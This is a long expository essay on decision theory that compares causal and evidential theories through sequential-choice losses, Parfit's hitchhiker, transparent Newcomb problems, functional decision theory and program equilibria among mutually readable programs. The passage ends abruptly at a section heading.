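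In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer describes a game in which you take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. If the predictor expected you to take one of the boxes, it put the $100 in the other. If it expected you to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The causal values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. If the predictor is nearly perfect, causal theorists nearly always get an empty box.

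Suppose you must first choose between a room where you receive $35 and a room where you play this game. A causal theorist knows that she would take a box in the second room and probably find it empty, so she chooses the $35, even though she could have taken $40 in the other room. Spencer argues that a perfectly rational person would always prefer the second room. Choosing the first room is sensible for someone who expects to take an empty box in the second, but he thinks it is a mistake to be someone who would take that box.

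### A commons within one person

Gallow accepts that causal theorists lose the $60 but denies that this makes them irrational. If a person cannot bind her later self, her successive selves are like separate agents. Each can choose rationally and the person can still end up worse off, as herders do when each adds a cow to a common pasture. Gallow calls this an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons.

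The description fits a case that Spencer adapts from Ahmed. You may take a closed box alone or together with $10. The box contains $50 if the predictor predicted that you would take it alone, and a $50 bill if it predicted that you would take both. Before you look inside, you must also bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

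Taking the closed box and betting against the predictor guarantees you $25. If the forecast was right, you have $50 from the box and lose $25 on the bet. If it was wrong, you have the $50 bill and win $75. Taking both and betting on the predictor guarantees a loss of $15. Suppose the predictor is 90% reliable and you start out thinking that the closed box is equally likely to contain the money or the bill. Spencer treats the two decisions as a game between an earlier and a later self, with the earlier self's causal value first in each cell:

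| | Later self bets on the predictor | Later self bets against the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes one box | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Earlier self takes both | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The earlier self does $10 better by taking both, whatever the later self does, and the later self does better by betting on the predictor, whatever the earlier self did. So they lose $15 when they could have made $25. Spencer thinks both choices are rational. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong because it leads to guaranteed losses in sequential choice. He blames the idea that people have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, one that hides or discounts evidence any observer could see.

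A herder gains $9 at the others' expense, but the two selves want money for the same person and differ only in what they believe. The earlier self gives even odds on the contents of the box. The later self knows what the earlier one chose, which is good evidence of what the predictor expected. People with the same aim can reach a bad result if their evidence differs, as the two friends with lottery tickets did. In Spencer's two rooms, even this difference is missing. If each box is equally likely to contain the $100, both selves value every plan in the second room at $40 or $50, which is more than the $35. He concludes that the defence fails there.

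Memory and responsibility also connect the selves. The woman who pays Gallow's $60 remembers asking for A a minute ago, and she bears the whole cost. You can ask her why she didn't ask for B in the first place, but no single herder can explain why the pasture is bare. She can answer that if she had asked for B, she would now be paying for C. That explains why her first request made no difference, but she still has to defend her second decision.

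#### Are sequences open to criticism?

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that we have to treat a person's successive selves as we treat separate people. He holds that your options at any moment are only the decisions you can make at that moment. An option must be something you can do and believe you can do, and your options must depend only on your beliefs and desires. A hiker who could ford a swollen creek, but seriously doubts that she can, is not irrational to look for another crossing. A whole sequence of choices is not an option, because later selves make the later choices. So anyone who says "She ought to have asked for B and kept it" is criticising her for not taking an option she never had.

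Successive selves do not always share an aim, either. Hedden discusses Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young socialist who knows he will be a conservative by middle age. While young, he can arrange for $50,000 of his future inheritance to go to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give another $50,000 to right-wing ones. At both ages he would rather make neither donation than both, since they cancel out, but each self prefers to make its own donation whatever the other does. His case is much closer to an ordinary conflict between two people.

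Hedden thinks that if you believe you will carry out whatever plan you make, you ought to decide on the best plan, and that it is irrational to decide only on the first step. His defence therefore helps only people who doubt that they will carry out their plans, or who wrongly believe that they will.

He also thinks that some preferences are irrational whether or not they cost money, such as preferring apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. Gallow's causal theorist seems to have preferences like these, since she takes B over A, C over B and A over C when only two boxes are available. Gallow answers that the comparison between A and B changes when C is also available. A is better than C and C is better than B, which gives her a reason to take A that she lacks with only two boxes. He would be indifferent among all three. His answer may clear her of inconsistency,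 but he admits that she still loses the $60.

Other philosophers reject the comparison with separate people. Gallow cites Edward McClennen and Michael Bratman for the view that a person's earlier choices, and her reasons for them, constrain what she can rationally do later. If that is right, the woman should decide to ask for B and then keep it. Gallow points out that either CDT or EDT can be combined with a rule that you should keep to your best plan, so the dispute between them doesn't settle the question. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who separates two questions that such a rule would combine, a plan may be rational to choose if you could choose whole plans, but not rational to carry out one step at a time.

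Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT in which you follow the plan you would have committed yourself to at the outset. It saves the buyer his 20 cents on Monday, but if Tuesday's sale is the only decision, he still buys a box. It also allows a trivial early decision to change what you should do later. Suppose you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans your brain on Friday, and you face Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Under this rule you take one box, because on Thursday you could still have influenced the forecast and would have committed yourself to one-boxing. Without the peppermint decision, your first decision would come after the scan, and you would take both boxes.

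Their other example directly tests the comparison between selves and people. Suppose the buyer's wife deals with Monday's offer. She shares his bank account, his beliefs and his decision theory. If both follow ordinary CDT, she pays the 20 cents, as he would have. The authors are unsure what the plan-keeping version should tell the couple. A duty to keep your own earlier plans explains nothing when somebody else made the earlier decision, yet the couple loses the same amount as he would have.

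### The evidential theorist's losses

Evidential theorists can also be made to pay to avoid information. Gallow's evidential theorist gave up $60 of the orphan Oliver's money to stop him from telling her what was in the boxes. Wells shows that such a payment can be much larger. In the million-dollar problem, an evidential theorist who looks inside the closed box before choosing will take both boxes whatever she sees. Before looking, she values taking both at $101,000 and taking one at $900,000, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to look.

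Neither payment makes evidential theorists poorer on average than their rivals, so Wells looked for a case where everyone has the same opportunities and evidential theorists still earn less.

He goes back to the box that you may take for free or buy for $3,000. A fair coin determines whether it contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill. He adds a light controlled by a predictor, who forecasts whether you will buy the box. If the box holds the check and the predictor expected you to take it for free, the light is on. If it holds the bill and the predictor expected you to buy it, the light is off. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether the light is on. You may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look.

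Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. The evidential values after looking are then:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on and you buy the box, the predictor must have expected you to buy it, and in that case the light can be on only if the box holds the check. If you take the box for free instead, there is a one in three chance that it holds the bill. If the light is off and you take the box for free, it certainly holds the bill. If you buy it instead, there is a one in three chance that it holds the check. EDT therefore recommends paying $3,000 for a box you could take for free, whether the light is on or off.

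Before looking at the light, an evidential theorist wants to take the box for free, because that is worth $1,000 and buying it is worth −$2,000. She knows that seeing the light would change her mind, so she pays $2,000 not to see it. She then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 a round on average. A causal theorist, given the same chances by the coin, looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000.

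Wells considers the defence that the evidential theorist loses only because she cannot bind herself to look and then take the box for free. He answers that the causal theorist cannot bind herself either, and a limitation they share can't explain why one does worse. But the same answer also works against causal theorists in Utility Cycle, where neither theorist can bind herself and only the causal theorist loses $60. Gallow points out that anyone who accepts an argument like Wells's must also give up CDT, even the minimal form that Gallow himself defends.

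In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which evidential theorists earn less than causal theorists with the same opportunities. He finds four decision problems that Wells's example could describe. Evidential theorists do at least as well in each, though they typically have better opportunities. He also presents his own case, in which causal theorists do worse with the same opportunities.

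According to Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Ahmed objects partly that Wells's two players begin with different evidence. One knows that she will follow EDT at the second stage and the other knows that she will follow CDT, so they are in different situations when they decide whether to pay. Weatherson doubts that this criticism is fair. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer expects to find the closed box full and a two-boxer expects to find it empty. If such a difference in evidence undermines Wells's comparison, it also undermines the original argument that one-boxers are richer.

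### Two professors and a visitor

Elga's short play *Newcomb University* (2020) presents embarrassing cases for the two theories side by side. Professor Causey works in a building with unusual electrical outlets, which scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that the person will touch it, it shocks them if they do and shocks them slightly harder if they don't. If it predicts that they won't touch it, it gives no shock, and would play a pleasant tune if they touched it after all. Touching is better in both cases, so Causey puts his finger in every outlet he passes and gets a shock every time. Students and cats who leave the outlets alone are not shocked.

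Professor Evidentia wants to minimise the number of shocks that other people suffer. Last week, a device predicted whether she would shock a visitor, Ms Neutra, today. If it predicted that she would refrain, it gave Neutra twenty shocks. Evidentia prepares to shock Neutra, since doing so would be excellent evidence that Neutra will have suffered only one shock in total. When Neutra tries to tell her what happened last week, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears. The roles then reverse, and Neutra must decide whether to shock Evidentia. Evidentia agrees that a rational, kind person in Neutra's position would shock her, but she hopes that Neutra won't.

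Neutra concludes that both professors are mad. The professors answer that their situations differ only in superficial details, so anyone who thinks Causey should keep his hands to himself ought to side with Evidentia. Elga agrees that the two situations have the same structure, but he does not think we should look for a theory on which both professors are wrong. He suspects that readers never fully believe the story and keep picturing an ordinary outlet and an ordinary smoke detector. If the professors took that possibility seriously enough, stopping would be rational under both CDT and EDT. In his view, anyone who defends either theory also needs to explain why the opposing intuitions are so tempting.

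### When the richer theory depends on an irrelevant number

Weatherson offers a case that avoids Ahmed's complaint. You see how a fair coin lands and then announce "Up" or "Down". A demon who has not seen the coin, but has foreseen your strategy, tries to guess how it landed. Your payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and you announce Up | 40 | 400 |
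| Heads, and you announce Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, and you announce Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, and you announce Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, everyone announces Up. If it lands tails, EDT recommends Down. The demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails, which pays you 44, whereas if you were going to announce Up, your announcement would tell it nothing and its random guess would pay you 34 on average. An evidential theorist therefore gets 40 or 44, for an average of 42. Gallow's version of CDT recommends Up after tails as well. The demon then always has to guess at random, and the average payoff is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127. (Some other versions of CDT agree with EDT here.)

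If the 400 is replaced with another positive number, x, neither theory changes its advice, because they disagree only about what to do after tails, and x matters only after heads. But Gallow's theory then earns (108 + x)/4 on average, which is more than 42 only if x is above 60. So which theory earns more depends on a number that is irrelevant to the choice they disagree about. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists cannot consistently appeal to the riches of one-boxers. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also holds that those riches do not vindicate EDT, because its success does not generalise.

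Average earnings show which policy would be most profitable in a given environment. That matters if you are choosing a policy in advance, but someone who already faces the boxes has a different choice. The $60 in Utility Cycle is more troubling than a difference in averages, because the causal theorist can see beforehand that another sequence would leave her better off whatever the boxes contain. Ahmed argues that she cannot dismiss this. As Schwarz explains in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, the simplest argument for two boxes assumes that you should not choose an act if you know that an identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed thinks that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences. The causal theorist can resist by adopting Hedden's view of options, on which she can choose an act but not a sequence.

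A sure loss also doesn't show which rival theory to adopt. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions that make CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is similarly inconsistent. Someone who gives up CDT because of the $60, or EDT because of the $2,000, would have to give up one of those postulates too, or her new theory would face the same objection.

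## A stranded traveller and a promise nobody can enforce

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, describes two neighbouring farmers whose corn will ripen a day apart. Each needs the other's help to bring in his harvest. Suppose a day's help is worth $100 to the farmer who receives it and costs $10 worth of effort to the one who gives it, so each gains $90 if they both help. The farmer whose corn ripens first will already have his harvest in when his turn to help comes, so helping would then cost him $10 and gain him nothing. His neighbour foresees this and stays at home on the first day, so both lose their corn.

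The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, but the farmers move one after the other. A prisoner who has to guess what his partner is doing can treat his own choice as evidence, but the farmer who moves second has already seen what his neighbour did, so his choice gives him no further evidence about it. Real neighbours have an ordinary causal reason to help, because there will be another harvest next year. If there were no later harvest, it would make sense for the first farmer to help only if he could tell that the second would return the favour.

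### A driver who reads faces

In Parfit's hitchhiker, another person can tell whether you are lying when you make a promise. In the original story, in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), your car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver is a stranger. You promise her a large reward if she drives you home, where you keep your money. But you never do what you believe will be worse for you, and once you are home, paying her would be worse for you. You therefore know that you would break your promise. The driver can tell that you are lying, because a blush or your tone of voice always gives you away, so you spend the night in the desert.

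Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, raise the stakes. The traveller will die unless the driver takes her to the city, and she values the rescue at $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. If being left behind counts as $0, the outcomes are:

| | Driver reads you correctly | Driver misreads you |
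|---|---|---|
| You would pay | $999,000 | $0 |
| You would refuse | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Let r be the probability that the driver reads you correctly, whichever kind of person you are. Then

Value of being disposed to pay = r × 999,000

Value of being disposed to refuse = (1 − r) × 1,000,000

The disposition to pay is better when r is above 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025. When r is 99%, the disposition to pay is worth $989,010 and the disposition to refuse is worth $10,000. The threshold is slightly lower than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem because you hand over the $1,000 only if the driver rescues you, while a one-boxer gives it up even when the closed box is empty.

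The driver therefore needs very little skill at predicting who will pay. The wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that even a modest change in your chance of survival can be worth more than $1,000. Suppose a driver picks up 95% of the people who would pay and 94% of those who would not. If survival is worth $1,000,000 to you, the disposition to pay is worth $949,050 and the disposition to refuse is worth $940,000.

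Now suppose you have reached the city. According to CDT, you should keep your money, because paying cannot bring about a rescue that has already happened. EDT also recommends keeping it, although it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Since you are standing at the cash machine, the probability that the driver rescued you is 1 whether or not you pay. So d is zero, and paying just loses you $1,000. A traveller who follows either theory and can think ahead knows in the desert that she will not pay, so the driver leaves her there.

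Parfit argues that she cannot escape by deciding, in the desert, to keep her promise, because she cannot decide to do something she knows she will not do. She could decide to pay only if she already believed that she sometimes does what is worse for her.

### Two open boxes

Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a variant of Newcomb's problem in which you see what is in both boxes before you choose. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, you see $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other. The predictor's rule was to put in the million if she expected you to leave the thousand behind on seeing that both boxes were full.

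Yudkowsky and Soares call leaving the thousand "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver, and the payoffs support this. If you see the million, you get $1,000,000 by leaving the thousand and $1,001,000 by taking it. If the million is missing, you take the thousand and get $1,000. Each amount is $1,000 more than its counterpart in the desert. Adding the same sum to every outcome doesn't change how they compare, so the threshold is again about 0.50025, and CDT and EDT both recommend taking all the money you can see.

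Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing misleads them, because the traveller's story draws attention to a death in the desert, while Newcomb's problem draws attention to money left in a box. They add that refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life. But anyone who minds the betrayal enough has an ordinary causal reason to pay.

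Greene reports that Frank Arntzenius called people "insane" if they would take only one box when both are transparent. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers were evidential theorists. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasoning also favoured taking one box when both were transparent. They wanted to be committed to one box because the commitment would make the million likely.

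An evidential theorist has to explain why looking should make a difference. She takes one box when it is closed, although she knows she would take both whatever she saw inside. Greene cites a principle from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve that rules this out. Under that principle, if you can infer that you would regard one option as best whatever full information showed, you should choose it now. Taking both boxes whether or not you can see inside satisfies the principle, and so does taking one box in either case.

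### Theories on which you should pay

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), proposed assessing dispositions before acts. In the passage Greene quotes, a disposition is rational if you can expect your choices to benefit you at least as much with it as with any alternative. Gauthier then counted an act as rational if it expressed a rational disposition. He thought the best disposition was *constrained maximisation*, which means pursuing your own interest but keeping to mutually beneficial arrangements with people you expect to do the same. A constrained maximiser pays the driver because the arrangement leaves her better off than no arrangement would, and because someone without her disposition would not have got the ride.

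Gauthier's argument does not require people to be fully transparent. Suppose people meet in pairs to play Gallow's prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of $110, $100, $10 and $0. Half are constrained and half always defect. Two constrained people recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time, and otherwise both defect. A defector passes for constrained 20% of the time. Constrained people then average $45 and defectors $20. But if recognition falls to 60% and successful deception rises to 50%, constrained people average $34.50 and defectors $35. Whether constrained people earn more than defectors therefore depends on how well people read one another.

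Edward McClennen's *resolute choice* (1990) relies on a plan instead of a general disposition. In the desert, you compare the plans you could carry out. "Ride to the city and refuse to pay" is not really one of them, since the driver would foresee the refusal. "Ride to the city and pay" is the best of the rest, so you resolve to follow it. At the cash machine, you pay because paying is the next step of a plan you had good reason to adopt, without asking again what would be best from that point on. McClennen called his book a brief for rationality as "a positive capacity, not a liability".

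The theory applies only to someone who already has a plan. A resolute traveller made hers in the desert, but someone who first hears of the open boxes when she can already see the million dollars has no plan to follow.

#### Spohn's early decision

Causal theorists usually evaluate the act. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that they should evaluate the decision that causes it. He begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the prize does not depend on whether you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this, it is hard to see how you could intend to.

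In the usual causal diagram, one arrow runs from drinking to illness and another from the scanner's reading to the prize, and nothing connects the two. Spohn adds the decision as a separate node. If you decide before midnight to drink, your decision causes both the reading and the drinking, so it brings you $10,000 and a few hours of illness, which is worthwhile by ordinary causal reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, the decision is likewise a common cause of the prediction and the act. Spohn claims that a causal theorist should therefore take one box, and that this doesn't require anything to affect the past.

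He does not rely on correlation in general. He agrees with other causal theorists that if a gene causes both a desire to smoke and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless, you may as well smoke. If the desire caused the cancer by some route other than smoking, you should avoid having the desire.

Spohn's diagram suits the traveller better than it suits Newcomb's problem, because she makes up her mind while the driver is watching her, whereas people seem to decide only once they are in front of the boxes. Spohn replies that you may have been committed to taking one box all along without having thought about it, just as you have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

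Another difficulty is that Spohn takes deciding to include refusing to reconsider when the time comes. If someone did reconsider at noon, or at the cash machine, causal reasoning would favour not drinking the toxin or keeping the money. His argument shows why you would want to make such a decision, but not that it would be rational for someone who is free to reconsider to refuse.

#### Meacham's cohesive theory

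Meacham drops the requirement of an earlier plan or decision. Under his *cohesive* decision theory, you perform the act that you would have wanted to bind yourself to, whether or not you ever thought about it. Let S be a strategy that specifies an act for every decision problem you might face. Its cohesive expected utility, in the evidential version, is

CoEU(S) = Σ P₀(w | S) × u₀(w)

where w runs over the ways the world might be, and P₀ and u₀ are your *initial* probabilities and values. You find the strategy with the highest total and do what it prescribes for the problem in front of you. A strategy that includes paying drivers like this one scores higher than an otherwise identical strategy that includes refusing, because people who follow it usually get the ride. Arriving in the city doesn't change those scores, so you pay. The evidential version also recommends leaving the thousand when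 both boxes are open and full.

Some people have objected to Meacham that you should do what seems reasonable by your current beliefs, not your initial ones. He answers that a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of belief, so what you learn still affects what you do. If the objection is that you should maximise expected utility by your current beliefs, it assumes the standard theory, which he disputes.

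He is less sure what the initial beliefs are. Taking them to be the first beliefs you ever had seems arbitrary, so he prefers the beliefs you ought to have if you had no evidence at all. The theory's recommendations are also bad for people who cannot rely on themselves. An alcoholic might enjoy the company at a bar but expect to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink. The theory assesses each strategy as if she were sure to follow it, so it recommends going, even though she will probably drink.

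#### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) treats your decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed way of getting from beliefs and goals to an act. You ask which output would have the best results. You do this by imagining the function giving a different output and changing everything that depends on it, including other people's accurate models of you, while leaving everything else as it is.

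Their illustration is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will too, though neither affects the other. A good predictor's model of you is like the second calculator. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are only correlated, and you would learn nothing about one by painting the other green.

FDT can recommend taking one box while still allowing you to smoke in a case like Spohn's harmless one, because a predictor works out what you will do and a gene or lesion does not. In the desert, the driver is predicting what your decision function will output in the city. If you imagine it outputting "refuse", you also have to imagine her predicting that and driving on. Even after you reach the city, you are comparing a rescue that costs $1,000 with probable death. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory has its followers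 act as they would have committed themselves to act.

FDT has the same problem that came up with exact copies, which is that no one has a satisfactory account of what would follow if a program gave an output other than the one it actually gives. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They regard the problem as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

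It can also be unclear what counts as a prediction. Parfit's driver relies on a blush, which is not a model of anyone's reasoning. If the traveller blushes because she foresees that she will refuse to pay, the blush reveals her own prediction, and under FDT she should pay. If some inherited trait makes people both blush and break promises, the blush is more like the lesion, and under FDT she should keep the money. The driver might be equally accurate in both cases, and the traveller may have no way of knowing which case she is in.

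### Whether a good disposition justifies the act

All these theories start from a claim that causal theorists can accept, that it is good to be a person who will pay. Parfit denies that this makes paying rational. He describes a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The robber will probably kill the whole family even if he gets the gold inside, since they could identify him. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. He tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats are now useless, and the robber's best course is to flee. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", because taking the drug was rational but what the man says and does under its influence is not.

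A defender of Gauthier can object that the drugged man isn't reasoning, whereas the traveller at the cash machine is. Another of Parfit's cases answers this objection. You share a desert island with a man who has a bomb and always carries out his threats, and he has made you his slave. You manage to turn yourself into someone who ignores all threats and visibly believes that ignoring them is rational. Since threatening you would now only get him killed, he stops, and you are free. One day he forgets that you ignore threats, and threatens to blow up the island unless you give him a coconut. You know he means it, but you refuse, and you both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the belief that led you to refuse, but that the refusal itself is plainly irrational. So an act can be irrational even when you benefit from believing it rational. He allows that there may be other reasons to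 think it rational to keep a promise when doing so is worse for you.

Gauthier's "Assure and Threaten" (1994) offers a test that separates the two cases. You should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The traveller who pays is alive and $1,000 poorer, which is much better than being left in the desert. The islander who refuses is dead, which is worse than a slavery that would have left his life worth living. The test gives the verdicts most people want, but a causal theorist will ask why the traveller should compare paying with never having made the promise, when she could do better than either by walking away from the cash machine.

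Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Gauthier's test. They hold that if it is rational to commit yourself to something beforehand, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. That seems to require refusing to hand over the coconut, at least if a lapse like the bomber's was unlikely enough when you adopted the policy. They could accept this, since they think the best decision theory is the one whose followers get the most of what they want. They ask whether you would hide textbooks on the correct theory from a beloved daughter for fear that she would be persuaded and do worse.

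Schwarz, by contrast, thinks that if you have truly bound yourself to taking one box, you are no longer choosing when you face the boxes, but carrying out the plan like an automaton. He grants, for the sake of argument, that ideally rational agents could bind themselves this way and would do so if they knew about the problem before the prediction. They would then take one box, but they would not be *deciding* to take it at that moment, and he thinks nobody could rationally make that decision then.

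### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz also questions whether being a one-boxer pays. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, you face an open box with $1,000 and a closed one, and you may take the closed box or both. A demon has tried to predict what you would do in the original problem. She put a million dollars in the closed box if she predicted that you would take both boxes there, and nothing if she predicted that you would take one. Everyone should take both boxes in Revenge, because that choice has no bearing on what the closed box contains. If the demon predicts correctly, people who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000.

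With perfect predictors, a one-boxer gets $999,000 more than a two-boxer in the original problem and $1,000,000 less in Revenge. If the two problems were equally common, two-boxers would get $1,000 more per pair of problems. One-boxing is the more profitable disposition only if the original problem makes up more than 50.025% of cases.

A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that situations that reward trustworthiness are far more common than situations that reward untrustworthiness. People constantly judge one another's character and offer opportunities to those they trust, while demons who reward untrustworthiness are rare. This is a good reply if the question is what sort of person to become in the actual world. Another comment was that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another, so many everyday cases of trust may not be Newcomb problems.

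Yudkowsky and Soares might answer that Revenge is unfair. They accept that anyone can invent a predictor who pays people for following a foolish theory, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. They consider Newcomb's predictor fair because she responds only to the act she foresees, which anybody can perform. But Schwarz's demon also responds only to a foreseen act, though in a different problem, so Schwarz sees no reason to call her less fair than the original predictor.

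FDT is more flexible than a fixed habit of taking one box. If you expected to meet both demons equally often, your output in the original problem would also determine what you found in Revenge, and by FDT's own rule you should take both boxes in both problems. This saves the theory from losing money, but it makes the right choice in Newcomb's original problem depend on how common a quite different demon is. A causal theorist takes both boxes however common that demon is.

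Greene defends the general approach of judging decision theories by their results, which he calls success-first. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing medicines, and asks what the experiment should vary. The choice matters in James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, where a psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill in the street. Last Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he expected you to refuse the bill. Accepting always leaves people $1,000 richer if you vary the act and hold the bank balance fixed. But if you vary the decision theory people follow, those whose theory tells them to refuse mostly have a million in the bank. Both results are about causes and effects, so Greene concludes that the dispute is about whether to test acts or theories, and that a causal thinker can still endorse taking one box.

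His comparison explains the disagreement well, but it also shows where Newcomb's Revenge applies. Just as the results of a drug trial depend on which patients take part, the results of testing a decision theory depend on which problems its followers face. Greene wants a theory that keeps doing well across many kinds of case. Newcomb's Revenge suggests that we can't rank theories by success without some assumption about which cases to include, and how often.

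### Programs that read each other

A computer program can be read exactly, while a person's face is an uncertain guide to what she will do. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament in which each program plays the dilemma once against every opponent and receives that opponent's full text before moving. Each program gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

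If two programs each simulate the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. Howard's program, MIRROR, avoids this by comparing texts. It cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play the nine others. Each copy of MIRROR gets 2 points from each of the other four copies and 1 from each defector, for a total of 13, while each defector gets 1 point from everyone, for a total of 9.

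A program that contains its own text would seem to need a copy of itself inside the copy, and so on forever. Howard solved this by writing the program in two parts, the second of which is the first in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's first part matches the quotation, and that the rest of the opponent's text is the same passage in quotation marks. He included a working version in BASIC and noted that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper.

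Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the idea its standard form. Two people each submit a program, and a computer runs both. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither person gains by submitting a different one. With Gallow's payoffs, two people who submit "cooperate if the other program is the same as this one, otherwise defect" get $100 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the person who switched gets at most $10. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

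Always defecting is no longer the dominant choice, because the program you submit affects what the other program does. A causal theorist who expects you to submit the text-matching program will submit it too. But there is also an equilibrium in which both people submit programs that always defect, since neither can gain by changing alone.

Tennenholtz proved that the same method works for any finite game. The players agree on a combination of strategies and all submit the same program, which plays each person's part if all the texts match. If one text differs, the other players' programs hold its author to the lowest payoff they can force on her. Any combination that gives each player at least that much can be an equilibrium, so readable programs don't determine which agreement the players should make. In Gallow's dilemma the lowest payoff is $10, so it is an equilibrium for one player's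 program always to cooperate and the other's to cooperate only half the time, with average payoffs of $50 and $105.

#### One extra space

Text matching is also fragile. If you insert a space into one copy of MIRROR and adjust its quotation to match, the new program recognises its own copies but not the original. The two versions defect against each other, though they work in exactly the same way. Two people who cannot confer would have to write the same program, character for character, to cooperate this way, which is a much harder version of the coordination problem in Hi-Lo.

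One repair is for each program to look for a proof of what the other will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses provability logic to construct programs that cooperate even when their texts differ and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. The simplest such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

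Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If there were a proof of P, each program would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The proof system can check this reasoning, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So a proof of P exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument and derives the equilibrium. If the system proves only truths, it will never prove that a defecting program cooperates, so a person who submits a defecting program against a FairBot gets only the payoff of mutual defection. According to the survey *Math for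 AI safety* (2026), researchers have since formalised such games in the proof checker Lean, and an automated system writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that proving anything about an opaque program, such as a large neural network, may be difficult or impossible. They prefer a method from Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), which brings back simulation but prevents the endless regress. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright, and every program above it in the chain copies that move. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 19 simulations on average.

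With Gallow's payoffs, if you submit a program that always defects against this one, you get $110 in 5% of cases and $10 in the rest, an average of $15, compared with $100 for cooperating. In general, making your program cooperate raises the probability that the other cooperates by 1 − ε. You do better by cooperating when (1 − ε) × b > c, which is the evidential theorist's rule d × b > c with 1 − ε in place of d. A causal theorist also accepts the rule in this case, because what your program contains affects what the other program does.

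With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and for small values of ε the simulations can multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then sustain any combination of payoffs in which every player gets more than the minimum the others could force on her. They also prove that, without shared random numbers, programs based on simulation cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

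#### What publishing a program binds you to

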